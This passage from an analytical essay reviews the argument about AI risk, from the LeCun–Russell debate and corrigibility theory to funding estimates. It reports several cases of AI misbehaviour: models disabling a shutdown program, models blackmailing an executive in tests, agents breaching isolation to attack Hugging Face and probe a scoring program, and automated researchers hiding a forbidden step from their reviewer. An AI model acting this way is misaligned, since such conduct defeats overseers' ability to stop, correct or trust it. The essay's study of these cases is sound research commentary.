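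LeCun also argued that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it no longer has any reason to avoid the off switch. That is true of one cup, but not of a machine told to make as much money as possible on the stock market, the example that had started the thread. He thought that a second machine, built only to stop the first, would always win if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones. Yoshua Bengio doubted that one AI system could be relied on to judge another. He pointed out that when engineers train a network to satisfy a fixed judge, the results are poor because the judge has its own biases.

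LeCun and Russell both cited Facebook as evidence for their side. LeCun mentioned that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had later dropped time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell said this proved his case, since Facebook had given the wrong objective to a platform that reached billions of people. LeCun found the story unremarkable, because engineers had noticed the side effects and changed the objective.

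The Facebook case shows that capable people do choose bad objectives and that they can correct them, but the platform could not resist the correction. LeCun saw this as the point of disagreement. He thought it very unlikely that anyone would accidentally build a machine that was powerful enough to threaten humanity and had an objective nobody could modify. He also said that existential threats have to be designed as such. Russell answered with climate change, which nobody designed and which many people consider an existential threat.

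Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem while Russell might not, which would explain much of their disagreement. A 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people means an expected eight million deaths. *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun*, a later assessment, found little sign that the participants had changed their minds. Bengio has since changed his, and now warns of the danger more urgently than he did in 2019.

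LeCun also made a claim that experiments can test: subgoals that a machine works out for itself drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired goals do. If they were as strong, he argued, orangutans would try to dominate. But orangutans may not plan far enough ahead to see how power would be useful. If LeCun is right, it matters a great deal whether anything could hardwire such drives into machines.

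### Whether selection acts on AI systems

Natural selection does not need genes. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, takes three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin: a population varies, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks points out that web browsers meet all three. Internet Explorer lost its users, and Microsoft built the replacement on the same technology as its rival Chrome.

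AI systems meet the conditions too. Companies adapt them for different customers, build new versions from old ones and imitate whatever sells. Hendrycks imagines one company that tells its AI agent never to break the law and another that tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will usually do better. Other companies will then copy it, though nobody set out to produce an unscrupulous machine.

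Suppose that 1% of agents bend the rules and that they leave 10% more copies per generation than the rest. The ratio of rule-benders to the rest then grows by 10% every generation, and after about 48 generations they make up half of the population. Software generations can be very short, so this need not take long. But if people catch more than about 9% of the rule-benders in each generation and withdraw them before anyone copies them, the rule-benders' share of the population shrinks instead.

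The same three conditions can thus produce scoundrels or servants, depending on which traits people reward and how well they can see those traits. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich base their reply to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine* (2024) on this kind of difference. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but call these a bare minimum. Following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, they treat evolution as something that can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions.

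In the most Darwinian cases of evolution, offspring inherit small random variations from a few parents, and no one plans the result. AI development differs in almost every respect. Engineers borrow ideas from competitors, which mixes lines of descent, and they replace whole designs at once. Above all, they have some idea of what a change will do before they make it. Boudry and Friederich therefore compare AI to domesticated animals. In a Foresight Institute talk, *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry used the example of dogs, which people bred to be friendly and obedient.

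Breeding can change temperament quickly. The Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness in 1959, and by the tenth generation 18% of the pups sought human contact much as dogs do. But his team selected for tameness itself, while companies mostly select AI systems for performance. Farm animals show how selecting for performance can go wrong.

Hens that share a cage often peck each other, sometimes to death. A breeder who selects the individual hens that lay the most eggs may be choosing bullies, which do well partly at their cage-mates' expense. In the 1990s William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, instead selected whole families of hens by how well they did together. Within a few generations, annual mortality in the shared cages fell from 68% to 9%. Breeders who selected hens by individual egg counts had unintentionally favored violence.

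AI developers can make the same mistake. Hendrycks notes that an AI system can spread by being useful to people or by only appearing useful. A breeder soon finds out which dogs bite, but a company may not discover that its agent is hiding errors. Boudry and Friederich use the examples of aviation and nuclear energy to argue that fierce competition need not produce dangerous traits. In both industries, though, a serious accident is hard to miss and ruinous for whoever caused it.

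Hendrycks weakens his case by using "selfish" very broadly. He applies it to any behaviour that spreads an AI system's information at people's expense, intended or not, and says that an AI system that takes over someone's job is often selfish in this sense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which repeats the argument more briefly, adds the example of systems that help people build AI that is cleverer and harder to interpret. Such a broad definition would also cover the washing machine. The most successful AI systems may be selfish in this sense, but it doesn't follow that they will have "no motivation to cooperate with humans", as Hendrycks also predicts.

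Both sides agree that if AI systems began to reproduce without human supervision, selection would favour those best at staying in operation. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral" and consider it a grave danger. People still decide which systems to train, copy and sell, and the domestication argument holds as long as they do so with some care.

Boudry and Friederich also leave instrumental convergence aside in that paper. Boudry discusses it later in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), where he calls selection a proven way of producing selfish creatures and says that instrumental convergence depends on "contested assumptions" about how thinking and motivation connect. That complaint was reasonable when only toy problems supported the theory, but since 2025 researchers have been able to put working AI agents in situations like the coffee robot's.

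### Experiments on shutdown and blackmail

Palisade Research had AI models solve a series of easy math problems on a computer. It told the models in advance that a message might warn them of a shutdown, and that they should then allow it. Partway through, a message warned the model that the computer would shut down if it asked for the next problem. The model had access to the program that carried out the shutdown.

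In the first results, from May 2025, three OpenAI models sometimes disabled the program anyway. Codex-mini did so in 12 of 100 runs, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied. When Palisade left out the instruction to allow the shutdown, Claude interfered in 3 runs and Gemini in 9, and the OpenAI models interfered more often than before.

In "Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?" (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind looked for a more mundane explanation of this behavior, which news reports had presented as a machine refusing to die. They read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning and found that the model treated the mathematics problems as its main job and the shutdown as an obstacle. When they stated that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, Gemini, o3 and o4-mini all stopped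 interfering. The models also complied when the researchers simply asked them to shut down in the middle of a task.

This is strong evidence against a survival instinct, since rewriting a sentence would not remove an instinct. It is much weaker evidence against Russell's argument, in which a robot disables a person to finish its task. The Google DeepMind researchers found a model disabling a shutdown program for the same reason. But one clear sentence removed the behaviour, much as LeCun had predicted that a simple extra term in the objective would.

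The fix was less reliable than it first seemed. Palisade later ran more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models and several wordings. With some combinations of model and prompt, the model sabotaged the shutdown in up to 97% of runs. o3 and xAI's Grok 4 sometimes interfered even after Palisade clarified the instructions. Oddly, models were less likely to obey when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions.

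Palisade suspects that training is responsible. Developers reward models for solving hard problems in mathematics and programming, which may reward getting around obstacles more than following instructions exactly. If so, the process resembles breeding hens for eggs. Such training can strengthen any habit that helps a model finish its task, including removing whatever is about to interrupt it, without making the model value its own survival.

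In *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), Anthropic had each of sixteen models from several developers handle email at a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

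These rates are weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use. Anthropic had designed the story so that blackmail was almost the only way for the model to avoid replacement, and at the time it knew of no case of a model doing this outside a test. It also tested variations of the story. In the main version, the company's new strategy conflicted with the goal Anthropic had given the model, and the executive planned to replace the model. Either element alone could lead some models to misbehave, but misbehaviour was rare when neither was present.

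In one variation, Anthropic told the models that the replacement would share their goal and pursue it better. In Bostrom's theory, survival is valuable only as a means, so an agent that cares only about its goal should welcome such a successor. Yet some models still resorted to blackmail. Pinker would not have predicted this from a machine that never evolved, and Russell's argument does not explain it either. The models may have been imitating human stories, in which an employee who faces dismissal and holds a compromising secret tends to use it.

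Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. If the model were only playing a part, one might expect it to behave worst when it recognised the story as fiction. A model's statements about what it believes may not reflect what produces its behaviour, but the gap is too large to ignore. It also means that a model may behave well in a laboratory because it has recognised the test.

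In "Lessons from a Chimp" (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute thought the whole field was drawing conclusions too quickly. They compared it with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace at first believed that Nim, the chimpanzee he was teaching, was making sentences. When Terrace studied the video recordings, he saw that Nim was largely copying signs his trainers had just made, usually to get food.

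Summerfield and colleagues found similar faults in research on scheming, their term for AI systems covertly pursuing goals of their own. They complained of striking anecdotes, missing control conditions, weak theory and descriptions of models that assume human motives. The criticism applies rather well to the headlines about Palisade's first results, because a change of wording altered the behaviour so much. It applies less well to Anthropic's study, which did vary the conditions. The behaviour could still do harm even where the criticism is right. Nim bit people even though his apparent grammar was an illusion, and an agent that disables its off switch is harder to stop whatever we call its motive.

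### What the agents that attacked Hugging Face were after

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into computer systems. About 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nobody had given the agents a fictional scenario, such as one about an executive having an affair. METR investigated how the agents had reasoned and cooperated, and published its report on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical account.

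METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. Mounk describes them as searching for solutions and for hints on how to do well. On either account, the agents were trying to get a good result. METR did not report an attempt to gain power over people or to escape from OpenAI permanently.

The agents' messages are also evidence against a survival instinct. Singal's *Will AI Kill You?* quotes one in which an agent asked another to go ahead with a step if it accepted "permadeath", a video-game term for a death the player cannot undo. An evolved creature would normally need a very good reason to accept, such as saving its close relatives. But when other copies of a program can finish the job, ending one may not affect the task. The word also reflects the human writing these systems learned from, so we should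 not read too much feeling into it.

LeCun thinks the agents in the incident did what people had asked them to do. He is right that they were pursuing the task OpenAI had set, but no one had asked them to attack another company. His point is a good reply to people who expect machines to rebel, but it restates Russell's problem, because Russell's robot is also only doing as asked when it disables the person in its way.

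The incident is stronger evidence against LeCun's comparison with brakes. OpenAI had intended to include brakes by isolating the agents from the outside world and from one another, but the isolation failed. Singal reports that OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face got in touch. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. LeCun said in 2019 that people would correct machines' objectives whenever bad effects appeared, but they can do that only after they notice the effects.

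On the other hand, OpenAI did regain control, and no one died. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, told Mounk that extinction by AI is a "made-up risk" that people take seriously because of films, and he compared it to an alien invasion. The comparison is weak because several companies are spending billions of dollars to build AI, and no one is building aliens. Still, a successful break-in is far less serious than the end of humanity, and whether one could lead to the other depends on what such agents could do with the access they gain, not on their motives.

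METR's findings also need some caution. OpenAI restricted what the investigators could examine, which Singal found surprising after such a serious event. METR also had to infer motives partly from what the agents wrote, and an AI model's written reasoning does not always match what causes its behaviour. If the finding about the scoring program is correct, it supports Palisade's suspicion about training, because rewarding a system for high scores gives it an incentive to learn how the scoring works.

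### The version of the objection that survives

Pinker, Zador and LeCun were right that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and no experiment or incident so far has shown an AI system that wants power for its own sake. People who speak of machines longing for freedom or plotting revenge make the mistake Pinker describes. His objection also removes one bad reason to think disaster is inevitable. If dangerous behaviour comes from tasks, training and imitation, developers can change it, as the Google DeepMind researchers did with one sentence.

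The objection fails as a claim about behaviour. Machines without any evolved drive have disabled off switches, threatened people in tests and attacked a real company, and in most of these cases the task is enough to explain what they did. Premise (4) requires only that resistance sometimes helps with the task, that training and instructions fail to outweigh this, and that the machine is capable enough to succeed. The July incident met the first two conditions for about a week. Whether any machine could meet the third against all of humanity depends on how powerful it could be, and Pinker's argument about evolution has no bearing on that.

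The surviving version of the fear also changes which systems look dangerous. A highly capable system that answers questions and then stops may be safer than a less capable one with a long task, broad access to computers and a supervisor who has stopped checking. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. A machine can overstep such limits with no goal beyond finishing its task.

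## What friendly-AI research was meant to achieve

The early writers wanted donors to pay for a theory that whoever built a superintelligence could use to make it friendly and keep it friendly. Nobody knew what such a machine would look like, so the researchers began with philosophy and turned to mathematics later.

### Machine ethics, rules and cages

Machine ethics, a neighbouring field, studies how a machine ought to act. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) gives the example of a self-driving car that must weigh a small chance of injuring someone against a large and almost certain material cost. Friendly-AI research aims to build a machine that acts on the right answer once people have found it, and keeps doing so after it becomes much cleverer than they are.

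In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) objected to many people's first suggestion, which is to give an AI a set of rules like those of the novelist Isaac Asimov, whose fictional robots may not injure a person or let one come to harm. He argued that such rules make sense only to someone who already has human feelings. People also have hundreds of drives, so ten commandments would leave most of what they care about unprotected. A machine with a rule to keep people from harm might take away their liberty because it had no rule to protect it.

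Another suggestion is to confine the machine. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) thought it prudent to assume that nobody could hold a superintelligence by force. He also thought designers who tried would end up fighting their own machine, since every restraint would need another to stop the machine from removing it. In 2002 he played a confined AI in two typed conversations, and both times he persuaded his guard to let him out. He never published the transcripts, so designers can't use them to improve confinement. OpenAI's failure to isolate its agents in July 2026 is stronger evidence that confinement is difficult, and those agents were far from superintelligent.

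### Goals that survive a rewrite

A machine that can rewrite itself will keep only the features it has a reason to keep. In Yudkowsky's example, a programmer replaces the machine's fast method for sorting data with a slow one, and the machine sooner or later notices and restores the fast one. It would also remove a prohibition that served none of its goals. Friendliness therefore had to be something the machine would choose to build into its next version.

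A machine that protects its goals will also protect the mistakes in them, and Yudkowsky expected the programmers to make fundamental ones. He proposed that the machine treat what they wrote as evidence of what they wanted. He imagined a planet where people quarrel over which side of the road to drive on, though both factions ultimately want fewer accidents. If the programmers there make driving on the right a final goal, the machine will keep traffic on the right even if accidents increase. If it instead treats their instruction as evidence that they want fewer accidents, it can switch sides if it finds that the left is safer.

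The same reasoning might lead a machine to accept safeguards against itself. Suppose it agrees with its programmers that there is a 5% chance its goals are wrong. A safeguard would sacrifice one unit of good if the goals are right and prevent 100 units of harm if they are wrong. Its expected value is 0.05 × 100 − 0.95 × 1, or about four units, so a machine that wanted to be friendly would ask for it. A machine that wanted only to make paperclips would refuse, because it would measure the safeguard's value in paperclips. Yudkowsky accepted this limitation, writing that if the AI doesn't want to be friendly, "you've already lost". His book explains why an AI's initial desire to be friendly matters much better than it explains how to create that desire.

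### What people would want if they knew more

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* was an attempt to say what a friendly superintelligence should do. Yudkowsky did not trust himself or any other programmer to decide this for everyone. He proposed that the machine should predict what humanity would want under four conditions:

- *If we knew more.* Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in the sense that matters he wants box B.
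- *If we thought faster.* Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes would prefer a simpler method after another week's thought.
- *If we were more the people we wished we were.* Fred has decided to kill Steve, supposedly to protect others. In fact he hates Steve, and he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so the machine should not count it among his wishes.
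- *If we had grown up farther together.* People change their minds by living and arguing with others, so the machine has to predict that as well.

The machine then looks for wishes on which people agree. It weighs how strong and clear a wish is as well as how many people share it, so a strong, clear wish of 10% of humanity could cancel a weak, confused wish of 60%. It also takes less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If the predictions are too uncertain, the machine should ask a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess. When it finds agreement, it uses the result to decide what should replace it, which might be a better version of the same procedure or something else.

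People's wishes might not converge. Yudkowsky considered a world in which 20% of people care about fairness and 80% remain selfish however much they learn and reflect. The selfish majority might support a rule that lets anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them, because they would lose nothing by it. They might also vote to ignore the other 20% from then on. He called this "a real possibility" under his proposal.

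He still refused to add a bill of rights, because he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong and thought that programmers who fixed the outcome in advance would be taking over the world. Instead, he suggested a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve it or switch the machine off. But he warned that even a good future would contain something that horrified us, much as the America of 2000 would have horrified most Americans of 1800. The judge could not tell from being horrified whether the procedure had failed.

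Yudkowsky thought that predicting humanity's extrapolated wishes was the part of the problem that people most enjoyed discussing and least needed to solve soon. He banned such speculation on his mailing list except by people who donated to his institute, with a ten-dollar donation allowing 48 hours of argument.

### A machine that accepts correction

In 2014 the institute, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a technical agenda titled "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests", which concentrated on smaller mathematical problems. One concerned a machine that must prove its next version will reason correctly before switching to it. The logician Kurt Gödel proved that a sufficiently strong, consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency. The machine therefore cannot get its proof in the obvious way if the next version reasons as powerfully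 as it does.

Another problem was corrigibility, a machine's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. MIRI's *New paper* (October 2014) announced a report on the subject, published as *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015). *Corrigibility*, which Yudkowsky co-wrote, contains a good objection to relying on a machine's uncertainty about what people want. Suppose a machine has the goal of satisfying everyone but doesn't know what satisfies them. It would be willing to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it from drugging people.

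Soares and colleagues studied the simplest kind of correction, a shutdown button. They assumed a machine with a utility function, a rule that scores every outcome, and looked for a function with which the machine would not interfere with the button.

Suppose a machine expects to score 10 points from its normal work. If shutting down when somebody presses a button is worth 5 points, the machine has a reason to stop people from pressing it. If shutting down is worth 15, the machine has a reason to press the button itself, or to behave so badly that its programmers do. Setting the value of shutdown at 10 removes both reasons, but only until the work goes better or worse than expected. A technique called utility indifference therefore keeps adjusting the value of shutdown to match the score the machine would expect if nobody pressed the button.

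Soares and colleagues showed with a coin-toss example that this fails. The machine gets 10 points for heads and none for tails, so if it does nothing, its expected score is 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected score without a press would be 10, and the machine would get 10 points in compensation after tails. It therefore builds the arm, even though the arm has no effect on the coin. In a more realistic case, a machine might arrange its own shutdown whenever its work went worse than expected. It would also not give up even a fraction of a point to make sure that any machines it built could be shut down too.

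*Corrigibility* left the problem unsolved and said the eventual theory would probably look nothing like its own. Researchers are still working on it. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, proposes giving a machine the final goal of being shut down. If it learned how to escape human control, it would switch itself off and do nothing worse. Such a machine might threaten people to make them shut it down, as *Corrigibility* had warned, but Goldstein considers that danger less serious.

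### From friendliness to alignment

The list of research priorities attached to the open letter of January 2015 put these problems into a much larger programme. More than 8,000 people had signed the letter by the time Russell and colleagues published the list as an article. They divided the technical work into four areas:

| Area | Question | A long-term problem |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Did we build the system correctly? | Proving anything about a machine that modifies itself |
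| Validity | Did we build the right system? | Stating human values precisely enough |
| Security | Can we prevent deliberate tampering? | Containing a system that might itself attack |
| Control | If we built it wrong, can we still fix it? | Stopping a system from resisting shutdown |

A robot vacuum cleaner illustrates the difference between verification and validity. If it is instructed to collect as much dirt as possible, it can empty its container onto the floor and collect the same dirt again. An engineer could prove that it follows this instruction perfectly, even though it would be a bad vacuum cleaner.

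Friendly-AI research fell mainly under validity and control, and the article cited MIRI's work on corrigibility. The article also listed confinement, which Yudkowsky had dismissed, as worth studying if the other problems remained unsolved. Its short-term priorities included unemployment, autonomous weapons and the liability of carmakers. A computer scientist who thought superintelligence was a fantasy could therefore support most of the list, and researchers could apply its methods to existing products.

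Russell and colleagues cited MIRI's agenda and wrote of "aligning" the values of powerful AI systems with our own, still putting the word in quotation marks. Within a few years, "alignment" had largely replaced "friendly AI". Companies could adopt the new term more easily, partly because it leaves open whose intentions a system should follow.

Parts of the older programme continue under the new name. *Expert Survey* (2025), a study of research priorities in AI reliability and security, still includes decision theory and formal verification among the fields respondents could choose.

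### Whether anyone could do the work in advance

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. One version of this objection is about timing, which better forecasts could settle. The more fundamental version is that nobody can make a machine safe without knowing how it works, just as nobody could have designed a seat belt before there were cars.

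Russell and colleagues compared a modest investment in the research to home insurance, which is worth buying even if a fire is unlikely. This answers the doubt about timing but not the one about usefulness. Insurance pays out however the fire starts, while research on the wrong kind of machine may be worth nothing. Soares and colleagues argued more persuasively that people should understand how to keep a system correctable before they build one that can resist or deceive them. This is a reason to start early, but it doesn't guarantee useful results.

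The evidence so far supports the early researchers' choice of questions, but also the critics' doubts about their solutions. Experimenters have since found AI models that disable a shutdown program to finish their work, which is the behaviour *Corrigibility* described. But the Google DeepMind researchers stopped their model from doing this by giving it a clearer instruction, not a new utility function.

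Others objected that people don't agree on what friendliness means. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had warmly praised Yudkowsky's 2001 book, came to doubt that anyone could prove a machine friendly. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, he argues that a proof would probably need dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics, as well as a formal definition of friendliness, which is harder to write than it might seem.

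Yudkowsky replies that the programmers don't have to supply the machine's values. *What I Think, If Not Why* describes his plan as drawing on what the whole human species would endorse on reflection, instead of the designers' personal values. Disagreement remains because someone still has to decide whether infants count, how far to extrapolate, and what to do about the selfish 80%, and each choice could change the result. Yudkowsky admitted in 2004 that handing the decision to humanity was itself a decision.

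Nayebi (2026) presents corrigibility as a more neutral target than a full account of human values, because people who disagree about ethics can still agree that a machine should stop when told to. They may disagree about who should be allowed to give that instruction.

The objection that has gained the most force since 2015 is that the early theory does not fit trained neural networks. It describes a machine that can read and rewrite its goal in its own code, which a trained network cannot do. Yudkowsky did consider networks that could not understand themselves, but he thought this assumption was too favourable to rely on, because such a machine could not rewrite its goals and its programmers could change it without its agreement. This was a reasonable precaution, but it meant that he designed for a kind of machine that engineers have not built.

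Yudkowsky's warnings have held up better than his designs. The same list treats the assumption that people will be able to observe a machine's thinking as too optimistic. In 2004 he also warned that an AI trained to make people smile might learn a goal that it could satisfy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. That problem arises from training, whether or not the AI's code is readable. Even the question of whether an AI's goals survive a rewrite of its code has returned in another form, now that AI systems help write the code and choose the data that shape their successors.

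### MIRI gives up on finishing in time

MIRI itself lost confidence in the programme, reporting at the end of 2020 that its main line of research had largely failed. In March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* magazine that the training of the largest AI models should be halted worldwide and indefinitely. In January 2024 the institute said that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed soon enough, and that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research. It now sought an international agreement to stop progress towards machines smarter than people.

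This was close to what Bill Joy had proposed in 2000. Yudkowsky put a minus sign beside regulation and relinquishment, and a plus sign beside selective support for research, in the table of contents of his 2001 book.

MIRI's change of strategy is evidence against premise (5), that funding research beforehand is the right response. It carries some weight because the people at MIRI had spent two decades on the research and had strong reason to defend it. But they concluded that the work needed more time, not that it was impossible. They also wanted a method that would work on a superintelligence at the first attempt, which is a very high standard. By then most alignment research was done elsewhere, much of it at the companies building AI systems, and it had more modest aims.

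### AI systems that do alignment research

A study from August 2026 shows how different the work has become. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to find training methods that make other models behave better. They chose ten kinds of failure, including deception, power seeking and flattering agreement with a user's mistakes. Five agents worked on each kind in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents read the literature, proposed methods and tested them on small models. Each attempt used about half an hour of training on one chip.

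Three to five tests measured each failure. An agent's score on a test was the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that rose from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero, so an agent could not succeed by improving on one test and neglecting another. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, and hid one test for each failure from the agents.

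The leading method improved results on the hidden test for all ten failures. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and usually helped in longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The winning automated method was also the best of about 150, so luck probably inflated its score. Still, starting the agents with a human idea did not improve their results, and an agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

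These results would have been useful to the early writers, who also worried about deception and power seeking. But the method works only on failures that people already know how to measure. A higher score may also mean only that the model has become better at recognising tests. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that automated research could be more dangerous where people must judge the results themselves and might miss errors.

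Monitoring also caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 records of their work. Some resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance, and others hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer that had to approve their code. Chen and colleagues excluded these cases but could not exclude any cheating that the monitoring missed.

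## The argument for funding the research, and the objections to it

Premise (5) is a claim about how to spend money. The same money could buy mosquito nets or vaccines, so research on friendly AI has to do more good than whatever it displaces.

### The case for paying early

Bostrom set out the economic argument in "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013). Safety from extinction is a global public good, meaning that everyone benefits from it, including people who paid nothing. A company that makes its AI safer bears the whole cost but gets only a small part of the benefit. A country faces the same problem to a lesser degree. Most of the people who would benefit do not exist yet, so they cannot pay or vote. Bostrom inferred that markets and governments would spend far too little on preventing extinction. To illustrate this neglect, he showed that scholars had published more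 papers on dung beetles than on human extinction.

Neglect matters to a donor because the first researchers in a field can pick the easiest problems. One more researcher may well find something important that nobody has tried if twenty people work on a subject, but probably won't if twenty thousand do.

The last step in the argument for funding is that the research may need to start early. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a review by the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that a mature research effort may have to be under way years before anyone builds advanced AI, and that creating that effort could itself take a long time.

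### A worked estimate

Putting numbers on the argument requires guesses, but it helps to show which guesses matter. As an illustration, suppose AI has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people, which makes 80 million expected deaths. Suppose also that the whole field has $10 million, and that doubling this sum would lower the risk from 1% to 0.99%. The extra $10 million would save 800,000 lives in expectation, at $12.50 each.

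| Cost of doubling the field | Effect on the risk | Expected lives | Dollars per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | removes 1/100 | 800,000 saved | $12.50 |
| $1 billion | removes 1/100 | 800,000 saved | $1,250 |
| $10 million | removes 1/10,000 | 8,000 saved | $1,250 |
| $1 billion | removes 1/10,000 | 8,000 saved | $125,000 |
| $10 million | adds 1/100 | 800,000 lost | $12.50 per life lost |

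GiveWell estimates that its recommended malaria charities save a life for several thousand dollars. A donor should therefore prefer AI research if they believe the numbers in any of the first three rows, and malaria charities if they believe those in the fourth. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so by their standard AI research would be very good value even with the fourth row's numbers.

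The last row is the most troubling because a donor may not know whether the work helps or harms. If there is a 55% chance that doubling the field removes a hundredth of the risk and a 45% chance that it increases the risk by the same amount, the expected benefit falls to a tenth, and the price in the first row rises to $125. If the odds are even, the expected benefit is zero, however large the stakes.

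Anna Salamon, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, made an estimate of this kind in the closing talk of the institute's 2009 Singularity Summit. The New Atlantis (2009), whose reporter found the exercise silly, gave her inputs as a 7% risk and about 7 billion lives. She calculated that every $100 of funding would save about 800 lives, a hundredth of the cost per life in the first row. She warned the audience not to trust the calculation too much, then said that the bargain seemed robust. She later withdrew the word "robust" and lowered her estimate, though she still thought the value high.

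Critics later quoted the figure as the return on a donation to the institute. Her defenders objected that it was her estimate of the value of work towards a good outcome in general. The confusion is understandable, since she ended by calling for donations to AI research and to the institute.

Her inputs imply 490 million expected deaths. If every dollar prevented as many deaths as the first, about $61 million would prevent all of them. Donors have since spent several times that sum, yet the median answer in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey was still a 10% risk of extinction or of a comparably lasting and severe loss of human power. Either the returns fell very quickly or the estimate was far too high.

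*Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* describes how participants at a rationality camp reached a similar result by another route. They assumed a 10% risk from AI, and supposed that a hundred good papers, at $100,000 each, would win over the 30% of researchers who did not take safety seriously. They also assumed that this would remove 30% of the risk. The risk would then fall by three percentage points for $10 million, which works out to 21 lives saved per dollar in a population of 7 billion, although the post gives a little over two. Its writer found even two suspiciously large. The conclusion is the same with either figure, so it depends little on the arithmetic.

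The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) makes a more careful case, based not on charity but on what people should pay to protect their own lives. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. Spread over twenty years, that is roughly 5% of GDP a year. Jones notes that Americans in effect gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

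Jones adds that such spending could be justified only if it is effective enough. The $100,000 is the price of removing the entire risk. If the money removes only a hundredth of the risk, each American should pay $1,000 in total, or $50 a year. For the whole country, that is still about $17 billion a year, far more than anyone is known to spend on AI safety.

### Who has paid, and how much

The institute's early funding was small. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky gives its 2009 budget as $541,080 and notes that it lost $118,803 to theft that year. Forbes (2009) reported that Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, had donated more than $100,000. In *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011), the institute thanked the people who had offered to match other donors' gifts, including Luke Nosek, another PayPal co-founder.

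In 2014 the institute, by then called MIRI, had revenue of $1,237,557. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford ran on about $1 million a year. Elon Musk's gift of $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in January 2015 was worth more than four years of the two institutes' combined income. The Future of Life Institute received over 300 applications, which asked for nearly $100 million in total, and that July it announced 37 grants worth about $7 million. The applications are good evidence that researchers wanted the money, but weaker evidence that they had useful ideas, because scientists apply for most of the funding on offer.

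Larger sums followed within months. In *The AI Wars*, Conn (2015) lists $15 million for a new Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the launch of OpenAI, then a non-profit, with $1 billion. The $1 billion was a pledge, and OpenAI later said it had received only about $130 million in donations.

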